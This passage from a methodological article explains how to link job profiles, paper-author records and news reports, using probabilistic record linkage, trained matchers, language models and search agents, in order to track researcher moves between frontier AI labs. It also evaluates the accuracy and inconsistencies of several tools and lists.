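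Even for published papers, counts for recent years take time to fill in. In *Questions on snapshot variance and ID drops*, a user compared two copies of OpenAlex from six months apart and found that one institution's count of 2024 papers had grown by about 19 percent. Over 15,000 works (about 5 percent) had also disappeared from the results. A tracker that compares an incomplete recent year with a complete earlier one will show a false decline.

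### Author lists, news and official records

Author lists in model reports partly make up for the missing papers, because they can name hundreds of engineers who publish nothing else. But some reports credit only the company. DeepSeek's R1 report marks people who had already left the team, which helps separate former staff from current staff, but no list can show who leaves after its release.

Long author lists can also cause technical problems. Fattori (2026) reported in *Affiliation loss in 100+ authors works* that OpenAlex was missing affiliations for papers with more than 100 authors. Several labs' main reports have more authors than that, so it's safer to copy the names from the report itself.

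Company announcements and news stories usually appear within days of a move, but they mostly cover founders, executives and well-known researchers. Reporters also watch some labs more closely than others, so a table built from news will show more departures from those labs. When several outlets repeat one original report, their articles together are no better evidence for a date than that report alone.

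Governments hold the most complete records. American employers report each employee's pay to the tax authorities, and the Census Bureau can link such records to its surveys. The public can't look up individuals in these records, although approved researchers can use some of the data under strict conditions. Payroll records also leave out most independent contractors and staff employed abroad.

Some official figures are public, but they don't name workers. The US Department of Labor publishes employers' applications for H-1B visas for skilled foreign workers, with the job title, pay and workplace. One application can cover several workers, and some never lead to a hire. In Britain, larger companies state their average number of employees in their annual accounts. Those accounts can come out most of a year late and cover only the British company, but they give a tracker an independent total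 to check its British roster against.

The table compares the sources as they apply to frontier labs.

| Source | Best coverage | Usual delay | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Staff outside China who keep a profile | Until the member edits it | A former employer listed as current |
| Revelio Labs | Large numbers of careers from online profiles | The profile's delay, plus the time until the next copy | Missing recent moves |
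| OpenAlex | Authors of research papers | Until the next paper | Merged and split profiles |
| ORCID | Researchers who register and use an iD | Until someone updates the record | An iD on the wrong person's paper |
| OpenReview | People who submit to machine-learning conferences | Often until the next submission | An outdated job history |
| arXiv | Authors of preprints | Days after submission | A missing or outdated affiliation |
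| Model-report author lists | Credited contributors to a model | Until the report's release | Former staff or outside collaborators counted as staff |
| Announcements and news | Founders, executives and well-known researchers | Hours to weeks | Uneven attention to different labs |
| Tax and payroll records | Nearly all employees in one country | Months, for those with access | Contractors and foreign staff left out |

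## Matching records by probability

A job profile and a paper that both carry the name Wei Zhang may belong to one person or two. The simplest way to decide is a fixed rule, such as linking two records when every field they share is identical. Binette and Steorts describe such rules as the most common method in practice. These rules are easy to explain, but they give a match on a common name like Wei Zhang the same weight as a match on a name that only one person has, and a single misspelling can prevent a correct link.

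Fellegi and Sunter's 1969 method weighs the evidence instead. It builds on Newcombe's idea of scoring agreement on a rare value higher than agreement on a common one. Scoring requires a good deal of work beforehand, though.

### Cleaning and transliterating names

A program that compares raw text would treat "Zhang, Wei", "Wei ZHANG" and "Wei Zhang, PhD" as three different names. Cleaning removes titles, accents and capitals, and puts the family name and given name in separate fields. Some sources print Chinese names with the family name first, so a program that always takes the last word as the family name would file Zhang Wei under Wei.

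To compare a name in Chinese characters with an English-language paper, a tracker has to convert the characters to pinyin. That step makes different names identical, so it helps to keep the characters too and compare them whenever both records have them. Not everyone spells their name in pinyin, either. The family name 张 is Zhang on the mainland but usually Cheung in Hong Kong and Chang in Taiwan, and Lü can appear as Lu, Lv or Lyu. Some people use an English given name at work, so a profile for Kevin Zhang and a paper by Wei Zhang can belong to the same engineer, a match that no spelling rule will find.

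Many systems add a phonetic code, which gives similar-sounding names the same label. The UK's Ministry of Justice (2026) uses one called Double Metaphone for surnames when it links records of people across the justice system every week. Double Metaphone works less well for pinyin names because it ignores vowels after the first letter, so Zhang, Zheng and Zhong all get the same code.

The ministry also looks for placeholder values, such as default birth dates and "unknown" postcodes, because they make strangers appear to have something in common. Job profiles contain placeholders too, including "Stealth startup", "Self-employed" and "Confidential". Two founders who both list "Stealth startup" have probably never worked together, so a tracker should treat the employer as missing.

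### Blocking

Matching Zeki's 20,900 people against all of OpenAlex's 100 million author profiles would take about two trillion comparisons. Blocking avoids most of them by comparing only records that share a feature, such as the family name. Records in different blocks automatically count as non-matches, so blocking on a field amounts to assuming that the field has no errors, as Binette and Steorts point out. If a researcher changed her family name when she married, the program never compares her job profile with her earlier papers, however well the other fields agree.

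The usual remedy is to block several times on different features. One pass might use the family name and first initial, another the ORCID iD, and a third the given name and employer. A match that one pass misses can then turn up in another.

Blocks on names also vary widely in size. MEDLINE, a medical database, had 15,980 papers by "J. Lee" among 15.3 million, and more than two thirds of its authors shared their name with at least one other author. Blocking makes the comparison feasible, but it leaves all the J. Lees in one block, and their records are hard to tell apart.

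### Comparing the fields

For each remaining pair, the program records how well each field agrees. An ORCID iD is either the same or different, but names can partly match, so a common choice for comparing them is Jaro-Winkler similarity, which runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).

Jaro-Winkler first averages three shares: the share of letters in one name that also appear at about the same place in the other, the same share calculated for the other name, and the share of those matching letters that are in the same order. It then adds a bonus if the names start with the same letters. Zhang and Zheng have four of their five letters in common, all in order, so the average is (0.8 + 0.8 + 1) / 3, or 0.87. The bonus for the two matching letters at the start raises the score to 0.89.

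Enamorado, Fifield and Imai used cut-offs of 0.88 and 0.94 to classify pairs of names as different, similar or nearly identical when matching American voters and donors in *Using a Probabilistic Model to Assist Merging of Large-scale Administrative Records* (2019). Under those cut-offs, Zhang and Zheng would count as similar, as would Li and Lin, which score 0.91, although all four are different family names. Requiring exact agreement is probably safer for short pinyin names.

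Jobs have dates, so comparing employers also means comparing dates. If a profile lists a Shanghai university from 2019 to 2023, a 2022 paper from that university fits well. A paper from early 2024 also fits fairly well, because papers often come out after the author has left. A 2025 paper is weaker evidence, and the tracker might count it as no agreement.

### From agreement to probability

Two numbers determine what an agreement is worth. The probability m is how often a field agrees when both records belong to one person, and u is how often it agrees when they belong to different people. Typing errors, name changes and gaps in the data lower m. Coincidence raises u. The documentation for Splink, a free linkage program, gives the formulas in Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*:

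- Weight when a field agrees = log2(m / u)
- Weight when it disagrees = log2((1 − m) / (1 − u))
- Total weight = log2(prior odds) + the sum of the field weights
- Probability of a match = 2^total / (1 + 2^total)

The prior odds are the odds that two records match before anyone looks at their contents. Because the weights are logarithms to base 2, each extra point doubles the odds. A total of 0 means a 50 percent chance of a match, and a total of 7 means about 99 percent.

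Suppose a tracker compares one job profile with 10,000 author records, exactly one of which belongs to the same person. The prior odds that any given record is the match are 1 to 9,999. The name agrees in 95 percent of true matches (m = 0.95). A common name also agrees with one wrong record in 1,000 (u = 0.001), which is realistic for a name like J. Lee, while a rare name agrees with one in 100,000 (u = 0.00001). A past employer agrees in 80 percent of true matches (m = 0.8) and 1 percent of wrong ones (u = 0.01).

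| | Common name | Rare name |
|---|---|---|
| Prior weight | −13.3 | −13.3 |
| Weight for the name | +9.9 | +16.5 |
| Chance of a match on the name alone | 9% | 90% |
| Weight for the past employer | +6.3 | +6.3 |
| Chance of a match on both | 88% | 99.9% |

Counting records gives the same answers. About ten of the 9,999 wrong records share the common name by chance, so the right one is among roughly 11. Only about one in 100 of those wrong records also shares the past employer, which leaves an average of 0.1 wrong records against 0.76 right ones. A record that matches on both therefore has an 88 percent chance of being the right one. For the rare name, the expected number of wrong records is only 0.1 even before employers are compared.

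If the past employers differ, the chance falls to 2 percent for the common name and 66 percent for the rare one. Enamorado and colleagues criticise the habit of counting missing data as a mismatch, since a true match can easily have gaps. They give a missing field no weight, so a profile that lists no past employer would leave the chances at 9 and 90 percent.

Dates can split the employer evidence into levels, each with its own m and u. In the invented example below, the m values add up to 0.8 and the u values to 0.01, the same totals as before.

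| Past employer | m | u | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a paper from during the job | 0.6 | 0.005 | +6.9 |
| On a paper from up to a year after it ended | 0.2 | 0.005 | +5.3 |
| No agreement | 0.2 | 0.99 | −2.3 |

The worked example assumes that the person is among the 10,000 authors, but many lab engineers have never written a paper. If the chance of being on the list is only 30 percent, the probability of a match falls from 88 to 70 percent when a common name and a past employer agree, and from 90 to 74 percent when only a rare name agrees. Trackers usually have to guess that chance. Splink's tutorial *Deduplicate 50k rows historical persons* applies three strict matching rules, assumes that they find 60 percent of the true matches, and estimates from this that one pair in about 7,362 is a match.

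Blocking also changes the calculation. If the program has already narrowed the 10,000 records to the 11 or so with the right name, the prior chance for each is about 9 percent, the same figure the name produced in the table. Adding the name's weight again would count the same evidence twice and raise the chance to 99 percent, so a tracker has to estimate m and u among the pairs that remain after blocking.

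### When the fields are not independent

Adding weights assumes that the fields are independent among pairs of different people, so two strangers who share a name should be no more likely than any other two strangers to share a country or a research field. AI researchers' records break this assumption. Two people called Wei Zhang are far more likely to have both worked in China than two authors picked at random. They are also more likely to share a field, since authors with Chinese names are more common in machine learning than in, say, history.

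Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the profile belongs to a Wei Zhang who used to work on machine learning in China. Of all author records, 15 percent are in China and 10 percent are in machine learning. But 80 percent of the other people called Wei Zhang are in China, and 20 percent of those work on machine learning. If m is 0.9 for both fields, the standard method multiplies the odds by 6 for the country and by 9 for the field, which raises the chance of a match from 9 percent to 84 percent. The correct multipliers are about 1.1 and 4.5, which raise it to 32 percent.

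Name-frequency adjustment solves part of the problem by using each name's own frequency as u, whereas the basic method uses one average for every name. With an average of 0.0001, the common and rare names in the earlier example would both get 49 percent, which is much too high for the common name and much too low for the rare one.

Term-frequency adjustment works best with the frequency of the full name. Splink's *Term-Frequency Adjustments* explains that Mohammed Khan is a relatively common full name even where neither part is especially common, so adjusting for each part separately would make it look too rare. For Chinese researchers, the tracker should count names in whatever form it compares them, because a name that is rare in characters may be common in pinyin.

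The tracker should also count how often a name occurs within the right group. In the invented data, ten of 10,000 author records might have the name Wei Zhang, including eight of the 1,500 in China. Treating the country as evidence separate from the name gives a 36 percent chance of a match, when it should be about 10 percent. Comparing the profile only with the records in China, and using the name's frequency there, gives about 11 percent. The tracker can do the same for field and country together if the groups are large enough to give reliable frequencies. Trained models and language models can instead learn such combinations from examples.

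Very rare names need a minimum value for u, because some of them are misspellings. Splink lets users set one, and its documentation uses 0.001 as an example. That would be far too high here, because it would give the rare name in the worked example the same u as the common one and lower its chance of a match from 90 percent to 9 percent.

Winkler (2000), in *Frequency-Based Matching in Fellegi-Sunter Model of Record Linkage*, tested adjusting for name frequency on two Los Angeles files of 20,000 records each. The adjustment increased the number of links from 12,455 to 13,136, mostly by adding pairs that shared a rare name but disagreed on some other fields. Winkler set the cut-offs so that fewer than 1 percent of links would be false, but called this a subjective judgment because nobody knew the true matches.

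A second test, on files from St Louis, is closer to a lab tracker's situation. Of the 2,777 records in the smaller file, 2,153 had no telephone number and 1,201 had no middle initial. Neither version of the method did well. The frequency adjustment mainly increased the number of uncertain pairs, from 157 to 269, because many records agreed on a fairly rare name but little else.

### Two thresholds and a reviewer

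Fellegi and Sunter's rule uses two thresholds. The program links pairs above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one, and sends everything in between to a person. With thresholds at 99 and 50 percent, it would link the pair that shares a rare name and an employer, and reject the pair that shares only a common name. A person would review the pairs at 88 and 90 percent.

To set the thresholds, the user chooses how many false matches and missed matches to allow. The program ranks every possible pattern of agreement by its ratio of m to u. It accepts patterns from the top until it reaches the limit on false matches, and rejects them from the bottom until it reaches the limit on missed matches. Fellegi and Sunter proved that this leaves the fewest pairs for review, but their result only helps if the values of m and u are right.

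*Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking* (2019) defines the false match rate in this theory as the share of non-matching pairs that the program links, so a program can have a tiny false match rate and still have low precision. If a program linked the profile to every author with the same common name, it would link about ten of the 9,999 wrong records, which is a false match rate of only 0.1 percent, but 91 percent of its links would be false.

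People usually choose thresholds by reading sample pairs or by comparing error measures at several settings, and *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) calls the choice subjective. The Ministry of Justice's tables give each record three person IDs, from a strict, a medium and a loose threshold, and users pick the one that suits their purpose. A lab tracker could likewise publish its count of moves at three thresholds. If the count doubles between the strict and loose versions, readers will know not to rely on it.

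Human review helps most when the reviewer can find information the program didn't use, such as a personal website that lists both the paper and the job. A reviewer who has only the name, field and employer that the program used has little basis for a better answer.

### Estimating m and u without known matches

Few trackers have a large set of confirmed matches from which to calculate m and u. The usual substitute is expectation-maximisation, or EM, which estimates them from the unlabelled pairs. *Linkage Free Dual System Estimation* (2019) describes the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

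1. Guess m and u for each field, and the share of pairs that match.
2. Use those guesses to calculate each pair's probability of being a match.
3. Recalculate m, u and the share of matches, counting a pair with a probability of 0.9 as nine tenths of a match and one tenth of a non-match.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers barely change.

For example, suppose three pairs have match probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and only the first two agree on employer. The pairs contain 1.6 expected matches, of which 1.5 agree, so the new m is 1.5 / 1.6, or 0.94. They also contain 1.4 expected non-matches, of which 0.5 agree, so the new u is 0.5 / 1.4, or 0.36. A real run would use thousands or millions of pairs.

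EM can't estimate the parameters for a field that it also uses for blocking, because every pair in the block agrees on that field. In the example in Splink's *Estimating model parameters*, a run that blocks on first name and surname estimates parameters only for birth date, city and email. A second run, blocked on something else, has to estimate those for the names. Splink usually estimates u separately, using random pairs of records, nearly all of which are non-matches.

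The bigger risk is that EM finds the wrong two groups. It divides the pairs of records in whatever way best explains the patterns of agreement, which may not separate matches from non-matches. If country, field and name tend to agree together, the high-scoring group may be pairs of Chinese machine-learning researchers, whether or not both records in a pair belong to the same person. Reading a few dozen high-scoring pairs with common names is a quick way to notice this.

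### From pairs to people

The calculation so far compares two records at a time, but a career history may require combining a job profile, several author profiles and a staff page. The simplest way to do this is to put all records connected by a chain of links into one group. Splink's *Methods in Linker.clustering* calls these groups connected components.

A chain of matches can join records that nobody would link directly. *Grouping Duplicates*, part of the guide to the linkage program Dedupe, gives an example in which records A and B have a 60 percent chance of matching, and so do B and C. Even if everything goes well, A and C have only a 36 percent chance, but with a threshold of 50 percent the program would still group all three. Records that give only an initial often cause this. "W. Zhang" could be Wei Zhang or Wen Zhang, so one paper under that name can merge two careers. *Transforming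 Pairwise Duplicates to Entity Clusters for High-quality Duplicate Detection* (Draisbach, Christen and Naumann, 2019) compares methods for breaking up such groups when some of their records are too different.

Another approach is to limit how many records from one source a person can have. Scoring each pair separately often links several records to the same one, because each score ignores the other candidates. In the worked example, all 11 or so authors with the common name would get the same 9 percent. A one-to-one rule would allow at most one of them to be linked to the same record.

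The links depend on how the program applies the rule. Suppose profile 1 has a weight of 9 with author A and 8 with author B, while profile 2 has 8 with A and 1 with B. *A Bayesian Approach to Linking Data Without Unique Identifiers* (2020) describes a "greedy" type of program, which links the pair with the highest weight first. It would link profile 1 to A, leaving profile 2 with B, for a total weight of 10. Linking profile 1 to B and profile 2 to A would give a total of 16. In the 1980s, Matthew Jaro, after whom the similarity measure is named, introduced a method that finds the combination with the highest total.

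A one-to-one rule suits a source where each person appears once. OpenAlex often splits an author over several profiles, so the rule would keep one of them and discard the rest. Splink lets the user specify which sources have no duplicates, so a tracker could allow one LinkedIn profile per person but any number of OpenAlex profiles. Splink can handle ties by dropping both links or by keeping the record with the lowest ID. Dropping both is better for counting moves, because a lower ID doesn't make a match more likely to be correct.

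A fault in the incoming data can suddenly make some groups of matched records very large, so the Ministry of Justice checks group sizes after each weekly run. It also keeps m and u fixed, usually for about a year, so that a change in the results is more likely to come from the data than from the model. If a tracker re-estimated m and u every quarter, a change in those settings could easily look like a change in staff.

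### Splink and fastLink

Two free packages handle most of this matching. Enamorado and colleagues wrote the earlier one, fastLink, for the programming language R. It can use outside information, such as how common a name is or how many people move between states each year. It also estimates its own error rates by adding up the chance that each accepted link is wrong. For example, if 100 accepted links each have an 88 percent chance of being correct, it estimates that 12 are false.

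Enamorado and colleagues used it to link two nationwide American voter files of more than 160 million records each. It matched about 95 percent of voters, around 30 percentage points more than exact matching, and found 20 times as many people who had moved between states as the existing method. The second result is more relevant to a lab tracker, because a move makes a person's records differ, and a method that relies on the employer staying the same will tend to miss people who move.

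The error estimates are less reliable when few people appear in both files. In simulations with California voter records, fastLink's estimates were accurate when at least half of the people overlapped, but with 20 percent overlap, fastLink significantly underestimated the share of false links. Comparing only people born within a year of each other reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Lab staff and paper authors may overlap by less than 20 percent, and their public records seldom include a birth year.

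Splink is a Python package from the Ministry of Justice. According to Real World Data Science (2023), it follows fastLink's statistical approach closely and can link companies or court cases as well as people. It runs on several database engines, including DuckDB and Spark (Bond, 2026, *Splink*), so it can handle very large files. It also adds name frequencies to the model, groups pairs into people, and charts how much each field added to a pair's score. A tracker could show that chart to someone who disputes a match.

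Neither package can make up for too little data about each person. Splink's *Fast, accurate and scalable probabilistic data linkage* recommends using several columns that are not highly correlated, such as full name, birth date and city. A lab tracker often has only a name, a field and a few employers.

### Linking 310,303 faculty to OpenAlex

In a recent large linkage of this kind, *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies*, Yan and Ni (2026) linked 310,303 faculty at American universities to author profiles in OpenAlex. They started from annual staff lists for 2011 to 2020, which give each person's university, department and rank.

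Blocking on surnames left 2,460,398 candidate pairs, or about eight per person. Looser versions had been rejected because common surnames produced far too many candidates. The blocking probably used more than the surname, since a name like Zhang or Smith alone would match thousands of authors. About 2.8 percent of faculty had no candidate.

Yan and Ni scored the pairs with weights they chose themselves instead of using the Fellegi-Sunter method. They added together scores for the name, institution, affiliation, discipline and number of publications. A match counted as high confidence if it scored at least 0.80 and beat the second-best candidate by at least 0.05, and as medium confidence if it scored from 0.50 up to 0.80 and led by at least 0.01. They kept both groups, which covered about 81 percent of the faculty.

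The margin is a sensible protection against mistaken matches between people with common names. If two authors called Wei Zhang score 0.91 and 0.90, the scores are too close to justify choosing either, so the program accepts neither. But the published thresholds have an odd gap. A best score of 0.85 with a runner-up at 0.82 fails, because the lead is too small for high confidence and the score is too high for medium, yet a best score of 0.60 with a runner-up at 0.58 passes. The margin also probably removes more people with common names than with rare ones, so the remaining 81 percent may include too few researchers of Chinese origin.

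The study describes its links as validated but gives no precision or recall from a checked sample. It reports that moving the thresholds by 0.02 changed the high-confidence group by less than 3 percent. This stability doesn't show that the links are correct, because a method can make the same mistakes at a threshold of 0.78 as at 0.80.

Yan and Ni identified 12,207 moves by 11,535 people from the universities' staff lists, counting a move when someone's employers in one year did not overlap with those in the next. So a wrong link to OpenAlex could give a professor someone else's papers, but it could not create a false move between universities. Anyone tracking AI labs lacks such lists and often has to infer moves from the linked records themselves.

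## Matching with trained models and language models

Yan and Ni chose their weights themselves, while Splink estimates weights from how often fields agree. A supervised matcher learns them from labelled pairs, which are pairs of records already known to belong to the same person or to different people. It describes each pair with numbers called features, such as how similar the names are, whether the past employers agree and how many years separate the records. Some features come from embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that are similar for texts on similar subjects.

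In training, the program adjusts its settings until the labelled matches score high and the other pairs score low. Logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, adds up the weighted features and converts the total, z, into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Suppose training has produced these invented weights:

z = −6 + 3 (same name) + 2 (same past employer) + 4 × text similarity

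Text similarity runs from 0 to 1. If a job profile and a paper share a name and a past employer and have a text similarity of 0.5, z is 1 and the probability is 73 percent. If the employers differ, z is −1 and the probability is 27 percent. With a cut-off of 50 percent, the program would link the profile to the paper only in the first case.

A neural network passes the features through several layers of such sums, so how much one feature counts can depend on another. With enough examples, it can learn that a shared country is weak evidence of a match for a common name like Wei Zhang and stronger evidence for a rare one.

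Text can help when there is little other evidence. She and colleagues used fixed rules to match their Chinese physics papers, but compared the papers' content as well as the usual co-authors, affiliations and citations. Their method found more true links than two earlier methods, which had recall of 60 and 66 percent on names written in Chinese characters. None of the three methods made a false link on those names. On the English versions, their method's precision fell to 95.3 percent.

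### Where the labels come from

Labelling pairs by hand is slow, so researchers often use ORCID iDs instead. Two records with the same iD count as a match, and two with the same name but different iDs count as a non-match. This produces thousands of labels with little work, but only for people who registered, most of whom publish research. An infrastructure engineer at a frontier lab may have no iD, one paper from graduate school and a job profile that mentions no research topic. ORCID-labelled data includes few people like that, so the test score of a model trained on it is a poor guide to how well the model would match them.

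A model trained on OpenAlex's own iDs could also learn to repeat the errors in them.

### American doctoral graduates

In *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025) linked dissertations in the ProQuest database to later papers in OpenAlex to find out where people with American doctorates in science and engineering go to work. For training data, they found 71,563 graduates with ORCID records. To avoid errors, they kept only the ORCID iDs that Crossref's records showed as authenticated.

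About 379,000 candidate links paired a graduate with a paper that had a compatible author name, and 51,132 of them were true. For East Asian names, only about 6 percent of the candidates were true. The features included embeddings of titles and abstracts, name frequency, years since the dissertation, and whether the graduate's adviser was a co-author. The team also used the ethnicity that another program predicted from the name.

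The first neural network trained on 25,000 true links and 25,000 false ones, and had 96.6 percent precision on that even mix. Among all the candidates, false links outnumbered true ones by more than six to one, and precision fell to 83.2 percent. The team then trained a second network to check the links the first had accepted.

| | Links accepted | True | False | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
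| First network | 60,054 | 49,968 | 10,086 | 83.2% | 97.7% |
| Both networks | 45,446 | 44,046 | 1,400 | 96.9% | 86.1% |

The second network removed 86 percent of the false links, but also 12 percent of the true ones. The team reports that precision stayed high across ethnic groups, which is important for a study of migration.

Precision on the full data is probably lower than 96.9 percent. The test covered all the labelled candidates, including the 50,000 in the first network's training sample. The labelled data also contained too few namesakes, because it could include a false link only if the other person also had an ORCID iD. Graduates had about 19 candidate links each in the labelled data, compared with about 246 in the full data. If the two networks accepted the same shares of true and false candidates in the full data, roughly 1.1 million of their 15.1 million links would be false,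 and precision would be about 93 percent.

Moves were harder to identify correctly than links. Shvadron and colleagues tested several rules for detecting emigration against the job histories that graduates entered in ORCID. The best rule, which required two consecutive years of mostly foreign affiliations, had 85.4 percent precision and 80.5 percent recall. It covered only graduates with at least five matched papers, which would exclude many engineers at a frontier lab.

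### New authors on arXiv

The arXiv study *Behind the Paper Explosion* matched most of its 778,676 author entries using shared identifiers and bibliographic records. It used a trained model only for the rest, comparing publication histories to link some authors who had several papers.

| Author entries | First arXiv paper in 2010–2024 | First arXiv paper in 2025 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked by direct evidence | 95.06% | 79.50% | 92.43% |
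| Linked by the trained model | 2.73% | 9.39% | 3.85% |
| Not linked | 2.22% | 11.11% | 3.72% |

The share linked was 96.28 percent overall but only 88.89 percent for 2025, because outside databases take time to index new work. The model's share of the links was also more than three times as large that year. A lab tracker would have the same difficulty with recent hires, who are often the people its users most want to find.

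These percentages measure coverage, so a program that linked every entry to a random profile would reach 100 percent. To measure accuracy, the researchers held back 1,190 author entries from training, with 5,397 groups of candidate profiles. They compared their method with Dedupe and with BEARD-fast, an earlier author-matching program, using the AUC, which is the chance that a method scores a random true match above a random false one. An AUC of 50 percent is no better than guessing. Their method had the highest AUC of the methods tested. The researchers also chart the precision and recall of their links and describe both as high, but they don't give either figure in the text. The test entries needed verified profiles, so the test probably excluded some of the hardest people to link.

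### Asking a language model to compare records

A language model can compare two records without labelled pairs. The user gives it both records and asks whether they belong to the same person. The model can use free-text job descriptions, and it may be able to match two company names that refer to the same lab.

Many tests of this method are of little use for tracking staff, because they don't match records of people. *Structured Multi-Step Reasoning for Entity Matching Using Large Language Model* (2025), for example, uses six standard datasets of products, software and citations.

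*Cross-Source Reasoning-based Correction for Author Name Disambiguation* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer test, in which language models looked for papers that a database had assigned to the wrong author. On about 5,000 papers by 50 authors, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an AUC of 76.0 percent and cost $25.01. DeepSeek-V3.2 cost $0.43, but its AUC was 66.5 percent. Even the more expensive model cost about half a cent per paper, so accuracy is the bigger obstacle.

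The team also trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on labels that GPT-5 had helped to clean. It scored 82.2 percent on the full test set, compared with 76.1 percent for Gemini and 61.7 percent for GPT-5. On a separate set of papers from 2024 to 2026, whose records often lacked affiliations, the small model scored only 70.8 percent and GPT-5 scored 63.4 percent. In one example, GPT-5 attributed a paper to the wrong author with very high confidence. All the commercial models tested date from 2025, and current ones may do better.

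Language models can also be combined with older methods. *LEAD* (Tuccari, Giammei and colleagues, 2025) linked an official register of Italian academics to author profiles in Scopus, a commercial research database. The 606 test cases included people with the same name at the same university, often in related subjects. The best method combined a language model's reading of the text with co-author and citation networks. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 96.7 percent, and it needed less computing than the language model methods. The best single source of evidence was overlap in the works that authors cite, which requires no language model but isn't available for lab staff who don't publish.

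### When a profile grows

Many trackers add records one at a time and show the language model everything already in a person's profile. In *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a problem with this approach. They showed each model between one and 16 verified records of a French company and asked whether another record belonged with them, using official registration numbers to check the answers.

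Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly accepted 0.5 percent of records from similarly named companies when the profile contained one record, and 24.5 percent when it contained 16. Its recall also rose, from 11 to 71 percent. Six open models showed the same pattern. Longer profiles mostly made the models more likely to answer yes, and only slightly improved the open models' ability to tell matches from non-matches.

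False matches also led to more false matches. When one of four records in a profile belonged to another company, Sonnet 5 with reasoning on accepted a second record from that company 24.5 percent of the time, up from 13.2 percent. In the Wei Zhang example, adding one of the academic's papers to the engineer's profile could make the model more likely to add another.

Longer profiles caused no such rise for Czech and Bulgarian companies, which could usually be identified from a single record with a full address. Han and colleagues did not test people, but a record with a name and a rough line of work looks more like the weak French records.

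They fixed this by using labelled data to set the threshold. With five of the six open models, the method found 1.3 to 2.1 times as many true links as comparing each new record with only the first one in the profile, with no detectable loss of precision. It took only 2.2 to 2.5 model calls per record. But the method needs a probability from the model, and the team could get only repeated yes-or-no answers from the Claude models.

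A language model may also rely on what it learned about a name in training. If its training data contained many articles about one famous researcher, it might attribute a namesake's job to that person. A tracker can check for this by replacing the name in both records with an invented one that is about as common. If the answer changes, the model was probably using information from outside the records.

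### Letting an agent search the web

A search agent is a language model that can run searches, open pages and decide what to look for next. Like a human reviewer, it can find evidence that neither of the records being compared contains. Tuccari and colleagues describe a system that translates names, searches the web in several languages and compares the profiles it builds. They expect such systems to struggle with large collections.

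The agent can also rely on a wrong page, and a second page may have the same source. On 20 June 2026, Monexus News (2026) published an article about John Jumper's move to Anthropic, based on a TechCrunch report and a post by the prediction market Polymarket. Another Monexus News (2026) article the next day also had two sources, one of them a Polymarket post. An agent that counted pages could treat these articles as two more confirmations, although neither added independent evidence of the move.

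### One question, many answers

Keenable SELECT, which produced the list of 19 moves mentioned earlier, reads thousands of web pages in a few minutes and turns them into a table. In August and September 2026 it produced many lists of researchers who had moved between frontier labs since January 2025. The lists are useful as examples of what an agent gets wrong, but they are not a reliable record of who moved.

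Keenable's *OpenAI and Meta account for half of the identified frontier-lab researcher moves* (2026) gives the lowest total for late August, 21 moves, and *Half of all frontier-lab moves ended at Meta* (2026) gives the highest, 51. The table below compares both with *OpenAI-to-Meta accounts for more than a third of identified frontier-lab moves* (2026), *Thinking Machines supplied the largest researcher corridor* (2026) and *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026).

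| List and its date | Moves | OpenAI to Meta | Leading destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keenable, 20 August | 38 | 14 | Meta (at least 21) |
| Keenable, 24 August | 21 | 7 | OpenAI (8) |
| Keenable, 26 August | 25 | 2 | OpenAI (10) |
| Keenable, 27 August | 51 | 13 | Meta (about half) |
| Keenable, 27 August | 50 | 14 | Meta (26) |

Some of the variation comes from scope. The list of 26 August counts moves to newly founded research labs, which most of the other lists leave out. Another version of *Frontier AI researcher moves since 2025* (2026) covers only five labs and finds 33 moves. *Meta raided OpenAI in mid-2025, then Anthropic drained Google DeepMind* (2026) includes Apple's model team and five founding hires at Thinking Machines, and finds 43 moves.

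Scope can't explain much of the difference in the number of moves from OpenAI to Meta, because every list includes both companies. If the count of 14 is roughly right, the 26 August list missed about 12 of these moves and the 24 August list about seven. Adding them would make Meta the leading destination in both lists, so the disagreement over which lab attracted the most people seems to come mainly from missed moves.

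The two lists from 27 August have similar totals, 51 and 50 moves, but one has 19 moves in June and July 2025 and the other has 26. They must differ in which moves they include, in the dates they give, or both.

The lists overlap more on famous people. The lists of 21, 25 and 51 moves all include the departures of Noam Shazeer and John Jumper from Google DeepMind, which Axios also reported. Testing the tool only on well-known researchers would therefore make it look more reliable than it is.

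In September, Keenable began printing the user's question above the answer. Nine lists from the first ten days of the month answer an identically worded question, and their totals range from 21 to 64 moves. Three have data up to 1 September: *21 documented moves between frontier AI labs since 2025* (2026), *Meta pulled in 11 researchers in 2025* (2026) with 25 moves, and *The AI talent war* (2026) with 46. *Meta AI's June–July 2025 raid dominates 64 frontier-lab researcher moves* (2026) has the highest total. One user added "Be extremely thorough" to the question and got 57 moves across 13 labs, in *57 researchers changed frontier labs since 2025* (2026).

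A longer list isn't necessarily better. *Meta's mid-2025 raid on OpenAI is the biggest corridor* (2026) has 52 rows, but nine combinations of researcher and route appear in two or three months. If each combination is one move, the list contains at most 43 moves. Ten of its rows rely on the same web page, so one mistake there could affect all ten. In the list of 21 moves from 1 September, 14 depend on one source each, and *OpenAI to Meta is the busiest corridor of the frontier-lab talent war* (2026) has three rows with no source.

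The notes below the tables also describe mistakes that the tool caught. *Meta's 2025 raid on OpenAI gives way to a 2026 exodus* (2026) mentions an extracted date for Jumper's move that was nearly four months too early. *27 moves between frontier labs since 2025* (2026) removed a move that left out an employer in between. Other mistakes got through, and *The AI talent war* credits one researcher with four moves but gives a route with only three.

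Even the longest lists leave out most departures. Wayt reported in *The SpaceXAI Exodus* that more than 50 researchers and engineers working on xAI's models had left since SpaceX bought the company. That is about as many people as most of these lists contain for all labs combined, although not everyone who left xAI joined another frontier lab. News coverage can also distort where people seem to go. The list of 24 August shows nobody moving from Google DeepMind to Meta, but according to Zeki's figures in Fortune (2026), 21 percent of the past year's leavers went to Meta and 25 percent to Anthropic.

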